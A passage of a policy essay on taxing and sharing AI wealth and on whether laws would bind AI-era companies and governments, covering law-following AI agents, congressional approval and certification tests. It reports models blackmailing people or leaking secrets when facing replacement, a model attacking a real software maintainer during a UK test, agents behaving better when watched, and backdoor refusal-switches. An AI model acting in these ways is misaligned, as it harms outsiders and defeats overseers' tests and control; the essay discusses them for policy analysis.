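Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes several narrower plans. Senator Mark Warner's bill would end a tax break for data centres, and Senator Ron Wyden's draft would add a tax on their operators' receipts. Representative Andrea Salinas would charge data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year. Congress has enacted none of these proposals.

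Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings told legislators not to expect much from a special AI tax, according to Leddy. They think it would slow AI adoption and might not raise enough money. They would prefer to tax income from capital in general, which the United States taxes more lightly than wages. A general tax would also avoid disputes over definitions, such as what counts as one robot, a question the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin raises in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

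Early laws can also make it harder to share the wealth from AI. ALEC, a group that drafts model bills for American state legislators, has written *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act*, which urges Congress to prohibit federal taxes that single out AI. If Congress passed such a prohibition, a later legislature would have to repeal it before passing a token tax.

### Alaska's and Norway's oil money

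Oil is a good test of whether a government must make rules for new wealth before the money arrives. Oil companies found Alaska's Prudhoe Bay field in 1968, and the next year the state sold drilling leases for about $900 million, most of which it soon spent. In November 1976, Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into a Permanent Fund. The pipeline that carried the oil to market opened about seven months later, in June 1977, so the rule was in place before the main flow of money began.

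The fund now holds $91 billion, according to Fortune (2026), or more than $120,000 per resident. Since 1982 it has also paid residents an annual dividend, which peaked at more than $3,200 in 2022 and is $1,200 this year. The constitutional protection for the fund's principal has held up much better than the ordinary law that sets the dividend formula. Legislators can't spend the principal without another constitutional amendment, and the fund has survived for 50 years. But since 2016 the state has usually paid a smaller dividend than the formula requires so that it can cover its budget.

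Norway took much longer. Companies found its first major oil field in 1969, but parliament created the oil fund only in 1990, and the government made the first deposit in 1996. The fund is nevertheless worth around $2 trillion, more than 20 times as much as Alaska's. Norway has produced more oil and saved far more of the proceeds, so the fund's size doesn't prove that waiting was harmless.

However, Norway had acted early on ownership and taxes. It claimed the oil under its seabed in 1963, founded a state oil company in 1972 and introduced a special oil tax in 1975. It could leave the fund until 1990 because the state already received much of the profit by then, and parliament only had to decide how to save it.

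Alaska also owned its main oil field, whereas companies own the leading AI models. A government that secured a share of AI profits in advance could probably decide years later how to spend or invest the money. Otherwise, it would have to obtain a share from companies that were already extremely rich, and the examples of Alaska and Norway don't show that this can be done.

When oil prices rose sharply between 2003 and 2008, several countries responded by seizing oil companies' assets or imposing large, unexpected windfall taxes. But KeyFacts Energy's *Oil Above US$100/bbl Revives Windfall Tax Debate Across Four Continents* (2026) warns that prices have often peaked by the time such a tax passes. A late AI tax would similarly miss the profits if one company earned huge sums for two years before its rivals caught up, but it would miss much less if the profits kept growing.

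Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, says that the modern income tax, the welfare state and value-added taxes came, "sometimes belatedly", in response to major shifts in the economy. By that precedent, a late law on AI wealth would look normal, but people who lost their jobs before it took effect would get no help from it in the meantime.

### Where the money could go instead

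Companies can move profits to countries with low taxes. According to the research organisation IGC (2025), about 17 percent of the windfall profits of mining, oil and gas companies between 2016 and 2023 went to affiliates in tax havens. An AI company could probably shift more, because its main assets are software and patents, which, unlike a mine, can be moved to another country.

A public shareholder would have some protection, because owning half of the parent company means owning half of its foreign subsidiaries. A consumption tax also helps, because the government collects it where the customer lives, regardless of where the company reports its profit. Sanders' bill adds rules against moving offshore. But none of these measures would stop companies from building new data centres abroad to avoid a tax on American ones, which the Tax Foundation sees as a danger of the Warner and Wyden plans.

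The profits may never appear if AI companies compete hard enough. The Windfall Clause would also collect less if profits were spread across several companies. If ten companies each earned $500 billion in 2060, each would owe $2.32 billion, for a total of about $23 billion, while a single company earning $5 trillion would owe $488 billion. The clause would therefore have to treat related companies as one, or a company could avoid most of the payment by splitting into ten.

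Real competition would also cut prices, so customers would receive much of the wealth as cheap services. This partly answers the objection, but someone with no income can't buy even cheap services. The gains might also go to landowners or chipmakers instead of AI developers. Altman's land tax and a general consumption tax would still raise money in that case, but a law aimed only at AI developers' profits would not.

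A company rich enough to owe these sums could spend heavily to get rid of the law. Sanders says AI companies' ability to spend against their opponents in elections already makes it harder to negotiate with them. Alaska's example suggests putting the main promise in a constitution and starting payments early, so that voters have something to lose. Shares may also be safer than a tax, because it is easier to lower a tax rate quietly than to hand back shares worth trillions. All of these defences depend on AI companies still having to obey the law.

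Sanders' fund would pay only Americans. That fits poorly with his bill's reason for sharing, which is that AI derives its value from "humanity's collective intelligence", including books, art and research. By that reasoning, a Kenyan novelist whose work helped train a model has as good a claim as an American one. *Democratising AI* (2023) likewise argues that profit-sharing should avoid widening the gap between countries that lead in AI and those that lag.

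O'Keefe and colleagues count international payments among the main advantages of their clause over most taxes. But $488 billion shared among 10 billion people would be about $49 each, so the money might have to go mainly to the poorest. Other governments could also tax the AI services their own citizens buy, but such a tax would raise the least in countries where few people can afford those services.

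A company may also break its pledge. When OpenAI set up a for-profit company in 2019, it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their money and promised anything above that to its nonprofit parent. In 2025, before there was any windfall to share, it restructured, dropped the limit and instead gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the company's shares. The nonprofit may or may not do better under the new arrangement.

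O'Keefe and colleagues admit that careful drafting can't stop a company determined to break its word. They propose that companies make small payments as their profits approach the windfall level, which would show whether they intend to pay. They also accept that a tax might be better overall, but they argue that the clause requires persuading only individual companies, while a tax requires a political majority.

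The pledge and a windfall tax could work together. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest releasing companies from the pledge if the combined burden of the pledge and their taxes became too heavy. A company that had signed would then have less reason to fight a windfall tax, and might even prefer one, because the tax would also apply to competitors that had refused to sign.

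## Whether law made before transformative AI would be obeyed after it

OpenAI publicly dropped the limit on its investors' returns, so courts, officials and journalists could examine the new arrangement. A company that broke a pledge after transformative AI arrived might own AI systems that could hide the breach or wear down anyone who sued. A government might own systems that carried out illegal orders without hesitation. The value of a law when transformative AI arrives before the law is enforced (C in the formula) therefore depends on whether anyone can still make companies and governments obey.

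### Promises about conduct after AGI

In a 2022 forum post, *Law-Following AI 3*, Cullen O'Keefe, who helped design the Windfall Clause, imagines two companies, X and Y, leading the race to AGI. They could agree to take the same safety measures and split the profits, so that neither had to rush. But X might fear that Y would build an AI agent whose only goal was to enrich Y's shareholders. That agent could create another one that secretly earned money and mailed cheques straight to the shareholders. The money would never pass through Y, so X would struggle to claim its share. Y's agent might also corrupt the legal process. Because X can foresee this, it probably won't sign, and both companies will keep racing.

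Suppose Y owes X $100 billion, and Y must pay that sum plus a penalty if a court finds a breach. If X has a 90 percent chance of winning, a penalty of about $11 billion is enough to make cheating unprofitable, because 0.9 × $111 billion is about $100 billion. If Y's AI cuts X's chance to 30 percent, the penalty has to be about $233 billion, which may be more than Y can pay.

Countries may also break their earlier commitments. O'Keefe notes that Ukraine gave up its Soviet nuclear weapons in return for security assurances, which Russia later violated. AI could give states more ways to break agreements in secret. This weakens the case for making agreements early, behind a veil of ignorance, when countries don't yet know who will gain from them.

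O'Keefe proposes that both companies use only AI agents that obey the law and treat the agreement as binding. A neutral inspector, sworn to secrecy, could examine the agents and their training. Neither company could use AI against the other in a legal dispute unless both had access to the same AI. He admits that such a contract would probably have loopholes. The inspection looks like the hardest part, because the inspector has to predict how an agent will behave afterward.

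### Governments that need fewer people

Laws are harder to enforce against a government, since courts rely on officials to carry out their rulings. Governments also have practical reasons to respect their citizens, who pay taxes on their wages and serve as soldiers, police officers and clerks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states will heed their citizens less once they no longer need citizens' labour. This could happen without a coup or a hostile AI if each ministry and company replaced its staff for ordinary reasons, such as cost, until people had little influence left. The laws that protect citizens might stay on the books, but if a government ignored those laws, a strike would no longer hurt it.

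*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume AI will improve without interruption. If progress stalled while people still did half the work, they would keep much of their bargaining power. Norway also shows that a state with a large oil income can keep respecting its citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs people to run its courts and police. Its example is a better argument for building strong institutions early than for expecting them to appear later.

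Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that accountability rests partly on officials and soldiers who refuse or delay illegal orders. Replacing them with AI could remove that restraint. Suppose an illegal order needs the help of 20 officials, and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is about 12 percent (0.9²⁰). If 20 copies of one AI model with the same chance of refusing replace them, and all the copies decide alike, the chance is 90 percent. Real officials influence one another, so the true difference is probably smaller. The same uniformity could also protect people, because a model that reliably refused illegal orders would refuse them in every office.

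### AI agents that follow the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose building law-following AI agents. Such an agent serves the person it works for but refuses illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out legal ones. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when a violation would cause its boss too much trouble. They don't expect an agent to obey every law perfectly. They care most about constitutional rights and serious crimes, and they would let an agent take some legal risks, as people do.

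Such a requirement would have little effect today, because the law places duties on people and organisations, not on AI agents. O'Keefe and colleagues would make AI agents "legal actors", which have duties but don't necessarily have rights. Children are roughly the reverse, since the law protects them but expects less of them than of adults. An AI agent can read a law and adjust its behaviour, so O'Keefe and colleagues see no reason to wait until it qualifies as a legal person before giving it duties. The people who build and use agents would still be responsible, and would have a duty to ensure their agents follow the law.

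They illustrate the need for this with the example of a prisoner who has to take medicine every day for a month to save his eyesight. After he is rude to a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note to make the pharmacy stop the medicine, and the prisoner's sight is permanently damaged. Under current American law, the prisoner can sue the warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay the damages.

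If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue. The statute he would rely on covers only a "person", the state itself may be immune, and the medical staff might not be liable because the agent deceived them. So a law can lose much of its effect after AI arrives even if nobody repeals it. Requiring AI agents to follow the law would raise C for many older laws at once.

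Because lawsuits do little to deter governments, O'Keefe and colleagues want agencies to prove that an AI agent follows the law before they use it in a sensitive role. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest that Congress make this proof a condition of funding. They care most about surveillance, investigations, prosecutions, policing and prisons, and take no firm position on private companies. Courts could also cancel regulations that a lawless agent issued, and chipmakers could design chips that run only certified agents.

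Congress could add the funding condition to a budget passed after the first powerful AI system arrives. But it has to do so before the government depends on obedient AI agents for its police and army, because a president in that position might ignore Congress altogether.

### Disputes over what the law requires

An AI agent that follows the law needs to know whose reading of the law to follow. The American president can interpret the law for the executive branch, so an agent might receive an order that government lawyers have already declared legal. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require the agent to refuse. They consider having agents predict how a court would rule, but many questions about executive power never reach a court. Relying on courts also gives judges a lot of power, since one ruling could change how every government AI agent behaves. O'Keefe and colleagues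 suggest that panels of randomly chosen judges decide such cases.

The law can also be evil. A reader of O'Keefe's forum post pointed out that a law-following AI in the 1940s would have handed Jews over to the Nazis. The proposal therefore works better against rulers who break the law than against rulers who change it first. It could still force the second group to change the law openly, which takes time and warns their opponents.

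*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) argues that the legal side of the proposal is workable. Spanish investment funds are not legal persons, but they have their own tax numbers and assets, can be sued, and need a regulator's approval to operate. England's authorised unit trusts, another kind of investment fund, are similar. A government could give an AI agent its own pool of money in the same way and take fines from that pool.

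She is much less convinced by the technical side. If developers train an agent to obey the letter of the law, it may learn to find loopholes. If they train it to obey the spirit, it has to judge what the law is for, which brings back the disagreements about values that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid. This objection is strongest for vague laws and weaker for clear ones, such as a ban on forging doctor's notes, which an agent can follow with little moral judgment.

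Her more serious worry is "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law only while it expects someone to be watching. She cites an experiment in which researchers gave eight models 322 requests for help violating the laws of war. Most models refused more than 90 percent of them, and the best refused over 98 percent. But the requests were openly illegal, and the models only had to answer them. In another experiment, Anthropic placed 16 models in simulated companies and gave them ordinary business goals. When a model faced replacement or a conflict with the company's aims, it sometimes blackmailed people or leaked secrets. Every major model did something harmful in at least some runs, and direct instructions not to do so only partly helped.

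Too much obedience could also be a problem. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 40 scholars in Cambridge, reports that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. Legislators also write some rules expecting that officials will rarely enforce them, and automatic compliance would make those rules much stricter than anyone intended.

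Some participants feared that treating AI agents as legal actors would draw attention away from the companies that build them. Others thought that agents would need at least a few rights, such as a right to appeal, before a court could fairly decide whether they had broken the law. Participants also disagreed about how well lawsuits would restrain private companies. Insurers will pay many of the claims, and insurance doesn't seem to have done much to improve companies' cybersecurity. But few disputed that lawsuits would deter AI government agents less than human ones, so the case for the proposal is strongest for governments.

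### Approval by Congress

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) has since acknowledged a gap in his own idea of law-following AI, which is that such an AI can still exploit loopholes, because using a loophole is legal. He imagines a system that combines data the government already holds lawfully, looks for crimes and recommends prosecutions. It might find thousands of real crimes, but a president could also use it to examine opponents and overlook allies, and a defendant would find this very hard to prove.

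He would therefore have Congress ban AI by default from the most dangerous areas of government, which might include criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and military operations inside the country. To use a system there, the president would have to send Congress a description of it, its test results and the planned safeguards. Congress would then vote on an ordinary bill to allow that system. He models this on the Senate's power to confirm senior officials, because one AI system might eventually do the work of a whole department. Narrow AI tools and testing would not need a vote. A new congressional office would give both parties their own experts.

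Such a law would return some decisions to Congress. In *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?*, Goodwin and Salem (2026) argue that the government's reliance on private AI is moving policy out of Congress and the civil service and into procurement contracts, without public input.

O'Keefe considers it reasonable to worry that Congress is too slow and divided to judge complicated technology, but he thinks the alternative is worse. Under the default ban he proposes, a restriction would stay in place if Congress failed to act, whereas failure to pass an ordinary AI law leaves companies and agencies unregulated. This could protect citizens from abuse but leave investigators with worse tools than the criminals they pursue.

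The ban would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. O'Keefe proposes enforcing it with civil and criminal penalties for federal employees and suppliers who deliberately break it. Those penalties depend on prosecutors who answer to the president, and the president can pardon federal crimes. The ban would therefore work best while the government still needed many people who had reason to fear breaking the law.

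### An attack during a British test

An incident in July 2026 shows that current models do not reliably stay within limits. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attack did no real-world harm.

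Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports such actions in 10 of 122 runs across all seven models that AISI reviewed.

Nobody had told the model to attack an outsider, so the incident provides little evidence about how agents handle illegal orders. But it is directly relevant to the other half of the proposal, that an agent should not use illegal means to carry out a legal task.

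AISI then recreated the situation in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. According to AISI, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

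This matters for any law that certifies agents by their knowledge of the law. The Cambridge workshop's proceedings report that GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning. But Mythos 5 could give the right answer about harm and attack anyway. A high score on a test like LegalBench would therefore show that an agent can recognise a crime, but not that it will refuse to commit one.

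Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in this and similar incidents at AI companies was a lack of monitoring. Monitoring could be even harder in government because, as Forethought notes, much of the relevant work is secret and contracts often bar AI companies from keeping the data, so a company may never see what its model did.

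### Evidence that an agent would refuse

A useful test would give an agent real tools and a job, then order it to do something illegal. For example, testers could tell an agent at a simulated tax office to audit the president's opponents. They could then break the order into steps that each look harmless, or attach a false legal opinion. They would also need to give it lawful but unusual orders, because an agent that refuses everything is useless.

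Each order should appear in two versions, one that is obviously a test and one that looks like ordinary work. The figures below are invented.

| Order | Refusals when the test is obvious | Refusals when the work looks real |
|---|---|---|
| Openly illegal | 99% | 98% |
| Illegal, but split into harmless-looking steps | 95% | 80% |
| Lawful but unusual | 3% | 3% |

This agent would pass a simple exam, but the second row should rule out using it in a prosecutor's office. The 15-point gap suggests that it behaves better when it expects someone to be watching. Hernandez Delgado proposes a standard benchmark to look for such differences and cites a study that found them in five of 25 models.

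Government work also requires a very low failure rate. If an agency's AI agents had 100,000 opportunities a day to break the law, a failure rate of one in 10,000 would mean ten violations a day. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Those trials are informative only if they resemble the agents' real work, and the agency would have to repeat them after every major update.

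Even 30,000 clean trials could miss a backdoor, such as a secret phrase that switches off an agent's refusals, as O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan recognise. To look for one, inspectors would need access to the model and its training records as well as its answers. They would also need to watch what agents did after deployment and have the power to withdraw them.

All of this assumes that people can tell whether an agent's action was legal. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Courts, public explanations and the power to shut a system down normally work as separate checks. Rost expects them to weaken together when an AI is far more intelligent than its overseers, because each depends on people understanding what the system is doing.

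O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that trusted AI systems could help people monitor less trusted ones. But people would first have to establish that the monitors follow the law, which is easier if people can still check the monitors' work.
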